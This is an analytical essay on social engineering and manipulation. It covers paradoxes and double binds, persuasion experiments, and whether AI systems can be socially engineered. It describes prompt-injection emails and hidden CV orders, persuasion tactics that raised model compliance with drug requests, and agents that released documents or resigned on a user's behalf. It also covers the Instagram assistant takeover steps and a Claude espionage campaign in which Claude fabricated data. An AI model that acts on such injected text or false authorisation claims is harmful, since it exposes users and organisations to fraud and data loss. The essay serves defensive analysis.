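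In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected value. This seems sensible, since nobody has much practice telling one chance in 10¹⁶ from one in 10²⁰. The dialogue then considers how far the advice would help Pascal plan against future muggings.

None of these replies is generally accepted. A later dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, removes the magic. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint and argues only from plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect it. This version is a clearer example of paradox-based manipulation than Bostrom's because nothing the stranger says needs to be false.

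### Double binds

Philosophers invented Maria and Pascal, but the double bind comes from psychiatry and concerns contradictory orders. *Toward a theory of schizophrenia* (Bateson, Jackson and colleagues, 1956) used the term for a situation in which a person "can't win" whatever they do.

The Wikipedia entry *Double bind* lists the conditions for a double bind. The victim is involved with at least one other person, usually someone in authority such as a parent, and the pattern repeats. The other person gives an order and threatens punishment for disobeying it. They also give a second order, possibly without words, that conflicts with the first at a more abstract level. If necessary, they give a third order to stop the victim from leaving.

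For example, a father tells his daughter to hug her grandmother, but only because she wants to. If she does it at once, she is obeying him rather than doing what she wants. If she waits until she feels like it, she has disobeyed him. The encyclopedia article *Double Bind* calls this a paradoxical injunction. The father has not told her anything false, because an order is neither true nor false.

The double bind is a useful description of a trap that one person can set for another, but it is not an established cause of mental illness. Bateson and colleagues proposed that growing up with double binds could lead to schizophrenia. A review of the field, *Family therapy for persons with schizophrenia*, groups this theory with several others from the period that blamed the patient's family, and reports that none of them received empirical support. Family therapy based on these theories nevertheless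 grew quickly in the 1960s and 1970s.

The trader in the money pump wants Maria's dollars and has a reliable way to get them, while the father in the double bind may not want anything in particular and gains nothing from his daughter's confusion. But a double bind can make a gatekeeper easier for someone else to exploit. Suppose a manager tells help-desk clerks to complete every identity check and never to keep an executive waiting, and reprimands them for breaking either rule. A clerk dealing with an impatient caller who claims to be an executive will be in trouble either way, and may skip the check to end the call sooner.

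### Disrupt-then-reframe

Psychologists have tested a milder way of exploiting confusion. Davis and Knowles (1999), in *A disrupt-then-reframe technique of social influence*, had people sell cards door to door for charity. The sellers told some householders that the cards cost $3. They told others that the price was 300 pennies, waited about two seconds, and added that this was three dollars and a bargain. Stating the price in pennies is the disruption, and calling it a bargain is the reframing.

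Dolinski, a Polish psychologist who has reviewed this research and added to it, gives the share of householders who bought cards in the first three studies:

| What the seller said | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in pennies, then in dollars, then "It's a bargain" | 65% | 70% | 65% |
| Price in dollars only | 35% | 25% | 30% |
| Price in dollars, then "It's a bargain" | 35% | 30% | Not tested |
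| Price in pennies, then in dollars | Not tested | 35% | Not tested |
| "It's a bargain", then the price in pennies and in dollars | Not tested | Not tested | 25% |

The technique worked only when both parts were used in the right order. Sellers might have been more convincing when they expected it to work, so a fourth study taught each of its eight sellers only one sales pitch. Those using the full technique sold cards to 90% of householders, compared with 50% for those who gave the price in dollars and then said "It's a bargain".

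These results are striking for such a small change, but the studies were small. Feeley, Dietrich and Musone (2014) note in *Replicating the Pique Technique of Compliance-Gaining* that Davis and Knowles had as few as 20 people in a group. With 20 people, the difference between 35% and 65% is six sales.

Later studies mostly found an effect too. Fennis, Das and Pruyn extended the technique in three experiments in *If you can't dazzle them with brilliance, baffle them with nonsense*. According to Dolinski, the technique raised the share of passers-by who bought a lottery ticket from a quarter to 43%, and the share of students who signed a petition *for* higher tuition fees from 28% to 63%. Carpenter and Boster combined 14 studies in 2009 and confirmed the effect, which was stronger for good causes than for sales.

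Feeley and colleagues asked people leaving arts events to donate $3, and 31.4% gave after hearing the full technique, compared with 16.3% after a plain request. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could easily have been due to chance. Overall, the technique probably works, though perhaps less strongly than it did in the first door-to-door tests.

Researchers disagree about why it works. Fennis and colleagues think the odd price interrupts the objections people would normally think of. Kardes and colleagues think it creates an uncomfortable uncertainty that "It's a bargain" relieves. When they used the disrupted version to invite students to join a club for a small fee, 43% of those with an above-average dislike of ambiguity joined, compared with 17% of the rest. Carpenter and Boster suggest that people tend to accept a statement as soon as they understand it, and that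 distraction keeps them from noticing that the argument is poor.

On all three explanations, the seller exploits a weakness in how people think. The price was true in either form, since 300 pennies are three dollars, and "It's a bargain" is an opinion. But a seller could replace that opinion with a false claim, such as a discount that did not exist. In the second study, sales were 70% with the full technique and 35% in a group that heard the odd price without the reframing, so about half of the people who bought under the full technique would probably not have bought without it. A false discount used as the reframing could therefore be part of the means of making the sale. This is a counterfactual test on people, but it works only for groups, because nobody can tell which buyers would have refused.

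Dolinski also describes an experiment by Izabela Kubala in Poland in which callers asked people to take part in a telephone survey and claimed to work for a social research centre that did not exist. Some said the survey would take seven minutes. Others said it would take 420 seconds, explained that this was seven minutes, and added that it would take just a moment. The second version more than doubled the share who agreed. Both groups heard the same false name, so it can't explain the difference between them. It may still explain why anyone agreed at all, but Kubala would have needed a group of honest callers to test that.

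### Paradoxes and language models

In science fiction, a contradiction can destroy a computer. In the 1967 *Star Trek* episode "I, Mudd", the crew tell an android that a certain man always lies, and the man then says that he is lying. The android cannot work out whether to believe him. Smoke comes out of its head and it shuts down.

Language models don't fail in this way, but paradoxes cause them trouble. *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026) tested how models handle statements that refer to one another in a circle without contradiction. For example, A says that B is true, B says that C is false, and C says that A is false and B is true. Working from any one statement leads in circles because each depends on another. But only one of the eight combinations of true and false works, in which A and B are true and C is false.

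Bae built 56 such circular puzzles, each with one solution, and made two other versions of each. In the "grounded" version, Bae replaced the references that closed the circle with the words TRUE or FALSE, so that a reader could work out the answer step by step. In the "constraint" version, the same logic appeared as a list of conditions on ones and zeros, with no statements about truth. All three versions had the same solution. The models had to say whether a certain statement was true, false or impossible to determine, or whether the whole system was inconsistent, which was always the wrong answer.

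Bae ran the test on four open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 11B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-VL 8B. Their combined results were:

| Version of the puzzle | Correct answers | Wrongly called inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Circular | 32% | 45% |
| Grounded | 72% | 14% |
| Constraint | 18% | 9% |

The models called the circular puzzles inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than the grounded ones. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap, because the constraint version was even harder and the models rarely called it inconsistent. Unusual wording doesn't explain it either, because the gap remained when Bae compared circular and grounded puzzles whose text was about equally predictable to each model. Bae concludes that the models treat a circle of truth claims they can't resolve as a sign of contradiction. That rule of thumb gives the right answer for "This sentence is false" but the wrong one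 for every puzzle in the main test.

The effect was 57 points in Gemma, 44 in the larger Llama, and about 12 in both Qwen and the smaller Llama, though it was not statistically significant in the smaller Llama. Qwen, the most accurate of the four, called only 14 of its 112 circular puzzles inconsistent. All four models are fairly small or old, and Bae notes that closed models and reasoning models may behave differently.

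A smaller study found a similar tendency. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B to classify 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or undetermined. The model labeled 58 of them paradoxical, including 31 of the 32 real paradoxes but also 8 of the 17 coherent statements.

The closest thing to the smoking android in Bae's study was a model that kept reasoning until it reached the length limit. This happened in 4% of all responses, mostly Qwen's, and the program then cut the answer off. A confident mistake is a more serious problem for a model that acts as a gatekeeper. Company policies often refer to one another, and a model might wrongly decide that two of them conflict. Bae did not test what a model would do next. It could refuse the request, ask a person or ignore both policies.

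Bae suggests rewriting circular rules as plain conditions and passing them to a separate logic program. Giving the rewritten rules to the same model would not be enough, because the models were less accurate on the rewritten puzzles and detected truly inconsistent ones only 16% of the time, compared with 64% for the circular wording.

People have also called some contradiction-based jailbreaks social engineering, but under the working definition the term fits only those that depend on a false factual claim.

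### Pure and mixed cases

Suppose an office has two rules for visitors. Nobody may go through the inner gate without signing the visitors' book, and the book has to stay on a desk behind the gate. A stranger with no appointment points this out. The guard can't see how anyone could follow both rules, gives up and lets the stranger in.

The guard has used a real power for someone not entitled to it, as in social engineering. But the stranger said nothing false, so there is no falsehood for the counterfactual test to remove. This is a pure case of paradox-based manipulation. Checking the stranger's words would only have confirmed them, so the company needs to move the book.

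Small changes to the story give mixed cases:

- The stranger also gives a false name, which the guard doesn't listen to. The guard would have opened the gate without it, so the name was not the means.
- The stranger claims to be the lift engineer whom the guard is expecting at noon. The guard would have sent anyone else away, and the muddle over the book only gave the guard an excuse to skip a step. Without the claim the gate would have stayed shut, so this is social engineering, even though the contradiction helped.
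- The rules are in fact consistent, but the stranger says that head office moved the book behind the gate that morning. The contradiction is now itself the false fact, and the guard acts on it. This is social engineering too.

An observer who hears that the stranger "trapped the guard in his own rules" would mistake the last case for a pure one, and would have to look up the rules to discover the lie.

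The case of the clerk and the impatient "executive" is harder to classify. Suppose she thinks the caller is probably an impostor but sees a 5% chance that he really is the chief executive, who might dismiss her for refusing. She resets the password to be safe. Like Pascal, she acts on a claim she thinks is probably false. Her case still seems to be social engineering, because a quick call to the chief executive's office would have stopped the impostor, and he can't keep raising the stakes as Pascal's mugger does, since the worst he can threaten is dismissal. A strict reading of the working definition would exclude her case, because she has not accepted the claim. It makes more sense to treat a claim as accepted when the target takes it seriously enough that an ordinary check would have changed the decision.

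### Whether all social engineering exploits a flaw in reasoning

A critic might call this distinction artificial, because every social engineer exploits a flaw in someone's reasoning. Clerks, for instance, trust callers who sound like colleagues and rush when a request seems urgent. On this view, the liar and the trader do the same thing, and the false fact is only one of several tools for doing it.

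But a gatekeeper can reason well and still be fooled. In the earlier security question example, a few impostors gave the right answer, and a clerk who let one of them through had judged the evidence well and been unlucky. Voigt's soldiers in Köpenick were also right to think that a man in an officer's uniform was normally an officer. In both cases the mistake came from what the impostor told or showed them. The clerk and the soldiers would have refused if they had applied the same reasoning to the truth, whereas Maria knows the truth and still pays.

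The critic is right about many real calls, including the Clorox ones if the company's account is accurate. In those calls, saying that the caller "socially engineered" the agents describes only part of what went wrong.

The critic could also call a rule flawed whenever an impostor can pass its check. But every check that relies on evidence, including signatures and passports, can sometimes fail. If that makes them all flawed, then social engineers do always exploit a flaw, but knowing this no longer helps a company decide whether to ask callers for better proof or rewrite its rules.

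## Whether an AI system can be socially engineered

A clerk who resets a password for an impostor has believed a lie, but writers disagree about whether an AI agent that does the same has been deceived or just has a technical flaw. The working definition requires only that the agent's decision depend on something false, not that the agent have human beliefs. Some attacks on AI systems meet that condition, but others that people have called social engineering do not.

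### OpenAI's comparison with customer service

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls prompt injection "a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI" and compares it to phishing. In both cases, an outsider puts misleading text in front of a reader who can do something the outsider wants.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) gives reasons for the comparison. Early attackers could add a bare command to a Wikipedia page, and a model that visited the page would often obey it. As models became better at ignoring such commands, attackers began to put them inside a believable story.

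OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like a friendly follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring, with a list of routine tasks. It also claimed that the recipient's AI assistant had "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles. It told the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system", presumably controlled by the attacker. When a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails, the attack worked in half of the tests.

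A filter that scans for malicious text will probably miss an email like this, because any sentence in it could appear in an honest one. Catching it would require knowing whether the meeting took place and whether anyone had authorised the assistant. OpenAI points out that this amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A help-desk clerk has the same problem with a caller who claims the finance director has approved a request.

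OpenAI's proposed defence also draws on customer service. A company that lets its staff give refunds expects some customers to lie to them and a few to threaten them. It gives the staff rules to follow, but also uses software to cap the refunds each of them can give. ChatGPT has a similar safeguard called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when the model is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. The safeguard can work even if the attacker has completely deceived the model.

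### The case against the comparison

In *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, the technology news site The Decoder criticised an earlier version of this comparison, which OpenAI made about the agent in its Atlas browser. The article argues that social engineering exploits human weaknesses such as trust and inattention, while prompt injection exploits a flaw in how language models work. Companies can train their staff, but only the developer can fix the model. The article therefore concludes that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

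One of OpenAI's own test cases supports this criticism. An attacker sends a user an email with hidden instructions to write a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to set up an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and resigns on the user's behalf. A human assistant might fall for a forged note from the boss, but would be very unlikely to think an order in a stranger's email came from the boss. OpenAI says an update now catches this attack.

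The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a fuller account of the flaw in December 2025, written by David C. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* objects to the comparison with SQL injection and does not discuss OpenAI's comparison. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database behind it runs the text as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

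Language models have no equivalent of that separation. If a recruiter uses a model to score a CV that contains a hidden order to approve the candidate, the model may follow the order. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to prioritize the recruiter's instruction. But David C argues that these methods add a distinction that the technology doesn't make by itself, so the problem may never have a complete solution.

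*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer the source of a text largely from its style, even when a label identifies the real source.

The critics are right that this weakness has no close human equivalent. But The Decoder's contrast between trainable people and unfixable models is overstated. In the study mentioned earlier, more than a third of people still fell for an attack after training, and OpenAI does train its models against new attacks. Where a weakness comes from also doesn't determine how an attacker exploited it. The restructuring email contained a false claim about authorisation, and the attack may have succeeded because of that claim, whatever the reason models are vulnerable to it. OpenAI's broader statement goes too far in the other direction, because a model that obeys a bare command on a web page may not have relied on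 any false claim.

### What each view means for defence

The two sides recommend similar defences. David C also wants limits that don't depend on the model's judgement, and describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that can be led to misuse its power on behalf of someone who has less. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of misuse and the damage it does.

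David C recommends that when a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The rule came out of an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model that reads emails from strangers would have no tools that a stranger shouldn't use.

The rule is hard to apply to a help desk, because its job is to use its power for callers it has not yet identified. An AI agent there would have to start without the power to reset anything and get it only after a separate program had identified the caller. That is stricter than how most companies treat a human clerk, whom they trust to do both the check and the reset.

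OpenAI suggests giving an AI agent the same controls that a human worker would have in its position. This is a good start, since many companies already know how to limit refunds and require a second approval. But companies designed those controls for workers who almost always know who their employer is. Companies seldom have to guard against a clerk who reads an order in a customer's letter and carries it out as if it came from the manager. A company that copies its staff controls may therefore leave an AI agent with too much power.

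The two also differ on how much help better models will be. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person, though using one might not always be practical or affordable. David C advises organisations that cannot tolerate the remaining risk to consider not using a language model for the task.

### Persuasion experiments on language models

The comparison with social engineering is more useful if models respond to the same tactics as people. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Call Me A Jerk*, using the seven principles of influence developed by Cialdini, who was one of the researchers. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to insult the user and to explain how to make a regulated drug, both of which it often refuses to do. For each principle, they wrote a version of each request that used it and a control of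 similar length and tone that omitted or weakened it. They ran each version 1,000 times, or 28,000 conversations in total, and had a language model judge the answers.

The model complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of those that used a principle. When the researchers tested additional insults and drugs, the difference shrank from 39 percentage points to 28, which is still large.

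In the control conversations, compliance with the drug request ranged from under 1% with one wording to almost 100% with another. Small changes in phrasing can therefore affect a model's compliance as much as a principle of influence does. The principles moved the model in the same direction as they would move people, but Meincke and colleagues note that the effects were about ten times as large as those typical of social science experiments.

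These experiments are a kind of counterfactual test, because the control version removes one element of the request. In some versions that element was a false claim, such as an invented deadline or an expert's invented support, which is close to social engineering. In others it was praise for the model or a smaller request made first. Starting with a smaller request, which Cialdini calls commitment, doesn't require a lie, and it raised compliance more reliably than any other principle.

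### Whether newer models respond in the same way

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, repeated the experiment on three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. This time all the requests were for help making regulated substances. Across 126,000 conversations, the principles raised the share of full or partial compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose for every combination of model and principle, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant.

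The 16-point increase is less than half of what the first study found. The newer models sometimes recognised a tactic and named it in their reasoning. Meincke and Shapiro told PsyPost that compliance fell sharply when this happened, so they had to make the tactics less obvious (Dolan, 2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*). They also said that models were more likely to comply when told that a survey of people supported the request, but citing a survey of AIs had no effect.

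Results are more mixed for another well-known technique, door-in-the-face, in which someone makes a large request, expects a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. In the original experiment on people, this raised agreement from 16.7% to 50%. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested it on nine models, using 60 requests for a critical opinion about some kind of institution.

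| Model | Complied when asked directly | Complied after refusing a larger request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 is also one of the three models in the second Meincke study, where every principle made it more compliant. The same model can therefore respond like a person to one tactic and in the opposite way to another. The gains also depended on the kind of request. No model became significantly more compliant when Jordan used requests that the models had refused in public safety tests. Most of those requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code.

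The most likely explanation for the human-like results is that models learn from human writing, in which people often defer to experts and keep their commitments. Meincke and colleagues call this human-like behaviour "parahuman". It doesn't show that a model feels flattered or obliged, and it gives a security team little basis for predicting which tactics will work on a new model, so the team has to test each one.

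*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) makes no assumptions about psychology. It defines "synthetic social engineering" as deliberately deceptive or misleading communication that exploits an AI agent's responses to social cues and leads it to act outside its authorised objectives. An agent that receives a request has to determine separately who is asking, whether the evidence supports what they say, and whether it has permission to do what they want. Even if the requester is honest about who they are, the agent still has to check the evidence and its own permissions.

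In one experiment, an AI agent had agreed to help a second agent check a document. The second agent later asked it to release the document externally, which the first agent's user had not permitted. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the first agent tried to release the document in 43.3% of runs. This rose to 96.7% when the second agent added that the first had already agreed to help complete the work and should follow through.

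This case is hard to classify under the working definition. The earlier agreement was real but covered only the checking, so the reminder exaggerated it. If the model acted on the exaggeration, it relied on a false claim. If it would have responded the same way to an accurate reminder, the other agent was exploiting its tendency to be consistent. The experiment doesn't show which happened. In either case, a program that checked the user's actual permissions would have stopped the release, including in the 43.3% of runs without any reminder.

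### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026, Meta launched an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram, promising "action-oriented help" (Meta, 2026). People locked out of their accounts could use it to reset their passwords. At the end of May, hackers were sharing videos on Telegram that showed how to use the assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts.

Krebs on Security (2026), a security journalist's blog, describes the steps shown in one video. The hacker used a VPN, a service that disguises where an internet connection comes from, to appear to be in or near the target's home town. The hacker then started a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address. According to a report quoted in Schneier's *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026), the hacker gave the assistant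 the code, and it then displayed a button for resetting the password.

The code proved only that the hacker could read messages sent to an address the hacker had just supplied. It did not link that address to the account's owner, so the process was less secure than it looked.

The hacked accounts included those of the Obama White House archive, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and a senior member of the US Space Force. Some briefly displayed pro-Iranian images. The hackers also took accounts with very short names, which they said could be resold for more than half a million dollars. The method did not work on accounts that required a second proof of identity at login.

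Many reports said that hackers had fooled the chatbot. The Miami Herald's *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, a Reuters analysis, said that the attackers had talked the chatbot into handing over access. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as vulnerable to persuasion and trickery as human support staff. 404 Media's headline, *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, suggested that the hackers had needed no trick.

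Meta gave a different explanation in a letter to Nebraska's attorney general on 5 June. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) states that the support tool "functioned as intended". According to the letter, a separate piece of code should have checked that the email address in the request matched the one on the account, but a bug in that code let the system send a password reset link to whatever address the person had provided. A Meta spokesperson also said that the failure "wasn't due to the AI agent itself", according to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*.

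Meta reported in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) that the breach affected 20,225 people and began on 17 April, about six weeks before Meta discovered it on 31 May. According to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*, Meta considers 20,225 an upper bound because the accounts' real owners may have requested some of the resets.

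### A deceived gatekeeper or a missing check

In the request shown in the videos, the hacker lied about owning the account by calling the target's username "my username". Whether the hackers socially engineered anything depends on whether a decision depended on that lie, and the competing accounts differ on this.

| What happened inside the system | Effect of the false claim | Classification | Repair |
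|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant had to decide who owned the account, and it accepted the hacker's claim | Decisive | Social engineering | Take the decision away from the assistant, or give it reliable proof |
| The assistant passed on every address, and the code that should have checked them failed | None | Technical attack on a missing check | Fix the code |
| The assistant turned away suspicious requests but accepted this one, and the later check failed | Got the request past the assistant | Social engineering combined with a missing check | Both |

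A deceived gatekeeper applies a rule to false information. With accurate information, the same rule would lead to a refusal. When a check is missing, the system applies no rule to the attacker's claim, so the attacker gains nothing by lying.

The public evidence fits Meta's account better. The hackers made a short, polite request, and the videos show the assistant granting it without argument. Meta plans to fix the problem by making the system compare email addresses before it starts a reset. Meta knows its own code, while the reporters could see only the conversations. But Meta has an interest in blaming an ordinary bug for the failure of a new AI product, and it has not published the code or the assistant's instructions.

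Investigators could settle the question with a copy of the old system. They would need to send the username and the new address directly to the recovery software, without any conversation, because asking to add an address to an account implies that you own it, even if you leave out the word "my". If the software still sent the reset link, the later check had failed. They could then give the assistant a range of requests, some obviously suspicious. If it never refused one, the hackers' story made no difference.

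Even if Meta is right about the bug, a system that "functioned as intended" can still be badly designed. Willison (2026) thought the case hardly qualified even as prompt injection, and criticised Meta for letting a support bot complete a takeover in a single step. That criticism holds under either account. Schneier's conclusion that chatbots aren't trustworthy enough for this job may well be correct, but on Meta's account this incident is poor evidence for it, because an ordinary web form connected to the same faulty code would have failed too.

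The false location complicates this. According to the report that Schneier quotes, the hacker used the VPN to avoid triggering Instagram's automated protections. If those protections would have blocked a request from far away, the false location helped the hacker get the reset. That fits the wording of the working definition, with the protection software as a gatekeeper, although most security staff would call it evading a filter. Any social engineering may therefore have happened before the hacker messaged the assistant.

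### The espionage campaign that used Claude

A false story seems to have mattered much more in a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

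Anthropic had trained Claude to avoid harmful work, so the operators first had to get it to take part. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and said Claude was helping with defensive testing. Anthropic calls this "social engineering" of the model, putting the term in quotation marks.

The quotation marks seem unnecessary if Anthropic's account is accurate. Security firms routinely break into their clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Criminals do much of the same technical work, so whether Claude should help can depend on who is asking and why. The operators lied about who they were and why they were asking. If Claude would have refused without those lies, they got it to help people who were not entitled to its help.

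Besides lying to Claude, the operators used software that divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, that looked legitimate on their own. Claude might have done some of these for anyone. For those tasks, the claim to work for a security firm would fail the counterfactual test, and hiding the larger plan would have mattered more. Anthropic describes the role-play as the key but does not report what happened when Claude received the same tasks without the story.

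In its report, Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but adds that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, including passwords that did not work. Some outside security researchers doubted the claims about Claude's autonomy when the report appeared. The report contains no technical traces, such as network addresses or samples of the attackers' code, that others could use to check it. These doubts mainly concern how much Claude did and how well, but the account of the false identity also depends on Anthropic's word, since the company has not published the conversations.

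The operators do not seem to have deceived anyone at the organisations they attacked. According to the report, Claude got into those organisations' systems by technical means, using software flaws and stolen passwords. The operators deceived Claude, which was the gatekeeper to its own help.

This also affects the defence. Fixing a bug would have stopped the Instagram hackers, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that a check on the operators' employer had failed. Claude had only the operators' word for who employed them. A check outside the conversation, such as confirming a customer's employer before allowing this kind of work, would have tested the false claim directly. The sustained pattern of the operators' activity, which no single task revealed, exposed them.

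### Sorting the attacks

Since the working definition depends on whether a false fact was the means, social engineering can overlap with prompt injection and with jailbreaks.

| Attack | False fact | Social engineering? |
|---|---|---|
| A CV contains a hidden order to approve the candidate, and the model obeys orders from any source | None that matters | No, only prompt injection |
| A CV contains a hidden order that imitates the recruiter's own instructions, and the model obeys it for that reason | Who wrote the order | Yes, and also prompt injection |
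| An email falsely says that an assistant has authorisation to send out employee data, and the assistant relies on this | What the assistant may do | Yes, and also prompt injection |
| A user falsely claims to test security for a living, and the model helps with an attack it would otherwise refuse | Who is asking, and why | Yes, and also a jailbreak |
| A user praises a model until it reveals something it should withhold | None | No, only a jailbreak |
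| A user asks for the same information as part of an openly fictional story | None, since the story does not claim to be true | No, only a jailbreak |
| A user adds a meaningless string of characters that stops the model from refusing | None | No, only a jailbreak |

The two CV attacks are the hardest to tell apart, and the finding by Ye and colleagues explains why. If models infer who is speaking from a text's style, an order in the right style works like Voigt's uniform in Köpenick. Many prompt injections that look like bare commands may therefore contain a hidden false claim about their source. But this applies only if the model's response depends on the source. A tester can check this by adding an honest statement that the order comes from the candidate. If the model still follows the order, the disguise was not what made it comply.

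*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes tests in which an AI attacker impersonates someone and pressures an agent. In a separate condition, the attacker also directly commands the agent to ignore the safety rules. Comparing the two conditions shows how much the commands add to the impersonation and pressure. A third condition, with only the commands, would show how much the impersonation and pressure add to the commands.

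Repeating such a test shows how often a false claim matters. For example, suppose an email gets an agent to send out employee data in 50 of 100 runs, but in only 10 of 100 when the tester removes the false claim of authorisation. The claim then accounts for about 40 of the 50 successes, and the email is mostly social engineering. If the agent still sends the data in 48 runs without the claim, the email is mostly plain prompt injection, and checking claims of authorisation would do little to stop it. (These figures are invented.)

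Some jailbreaks also don't meet the definition because the model isn't guarding anything. A user who lies to a chatbot to get it to insult them has broken one of the developer's rules, but hasn't obtained anything the rule was meant to keep from them. The request for drug instructions in the same experiment is different, since developers withhold such information to protect other people.

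## How law and insurance treat deceived people and deceived machines

Whether prosecutors have a case and how much an insurer pays can depend on whether an outsider lied to a person, lied to a program or exploited a software flaw. Legislators and courts have defined these categories for their own purposes, and their definitions do not always match.

### The American pretexting laws

Two US federal laws punish people who use pretexting to obtain certain kinds of records. The older one, part of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, protects customers of banks and other financial institutions. Section 6821 of Title 15 of the US Code makes it illegal to obtain an institution's information about another person by making a false statement to its officers, employees or agents, or by giving them a document known to be forged or stolen. It also bans getting the information by lying to the customer,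 for instance by posing as the bank and asking for an account number. Offenders face up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

This is close to social engineering under the working definition. The offender has to obtain the information "by" one of these means, so the falsehood must have contributed to the result. A prosecutor who can't show that can still charge an attempt. The law lets a bank use these means to test its own security.

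The 1999 law does not cover telephone records, which were at the centre of a scandal at the computer company Hewlett-Packard (HP) in 2006. HP had been trying since early 2005 to find out which of its directors was leaking to the press. According to InternetNews' *Leak Probe Ripples HP Board*, interviews with the directors failed to identify the leaker, so HP hired a consulting firm, which hired another company to find out whom the directors had been calling. The Christian Science Monitor's *HP board flap raises wider privacy issues* reports that the investigators used Social Security numbers to impersonate directors and journalists. The phone companies then released the records.

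By April 2006 the investigators thought they had identified the director who was the source. When the board voted in May to ask that director to resign, another director, Thomas Perkins, objected to how the company was handling the matter and resigned. *In the Matter of Hewlett-Packard Company* (2007), an order from the US financial markets regulator, the SEC, found that HP had broken the law by not disclosing Perkins's reasons at the time. HP disclosed them in September 2006. It also admitted that its detectives had used pretexting to get the phone records of directors, journalists, employees and their relatives, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hewlett-Packard settles SEC claim over director's resignation tied to spying scandal* (2007).

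People disagreed about whether the pretexting was illegal. A committee of HP's board said the practice "was not generally unlawful", and the board's outside lawyer, Larry Sonsini, had called HP's use of it "within legal limits". Ed Whitfield, who chaired a congressional hearing on the affair, thought it was probably illegal and wanted a law that explicitly banned it. In his prepared statement, printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal* (2006), he treats "pretexting" and "social engineering" as the same thing, using fraud, deceit and impersonation to acquire someone's personal records without consent. That definition is much narrower than most security definitions because it requires deception and covers only records. In December HP agreed to pay $14.5 million to settle civil claims in California, according to the Reporters Committee for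 Freedom of the Press' *HP to pay $14.5 million settlement in 'pretexting' scandal* (2006).

The Senate passed the US Congress' *Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act of 2006* (2007) the day after a court approved that settlement. The House of Representatives had passed the bill in April, months before the public knew what HP had done. But publicity from the scandal may well have helped the bill through the Senate, and people often connect the two.

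The Act makes it a crime to obtain confidential phone records by making a false statement to a phone company's employee or customer, or by giving the company a false document. It also covers getting into a customer's account over the internet without the customer's permission, which may not involve deceiving anyone. The maximum sentence is ten years, and attempts are also crimes. The Act also punishes people who buy or receive records they have reason to know were obtained fraudulently. This matters in a case like HP's, where the people who wanted the records were several contracts away from the people who told the lies.

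Both laws assume that a person hears the lie, which could be a problem when a company uses an AI model to answer customers. In the 1999 law, an "agent" is someone who acts on the bank's behalf, and lawyers have traditionally used the word only for people and organisations. A caller who lied only to a bank's AI model might therefore not have broken that law. The phone records law has a similar gap for spoken lies, but if the lie led the model to give the caller access to a customer's online account, that law's rule about internet access would probably apply.

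### Whether a machine can be deceived in English law

Until 2007, several offences in England and Wales required the defendant to have obtained something "by deception", which implied that somebody had believed something false. The minister Baroness Scotland (2004) gave the usual view in a written statement to Parliament: "a machine has no mind and so cannot be 'deceived'". If someone cheated a machine out of goods, prosecutors could usually charge theft instead. But someone who used another person's card details to pay for a service on a website had taken no property and deceived no person, so they might have committed no offence.

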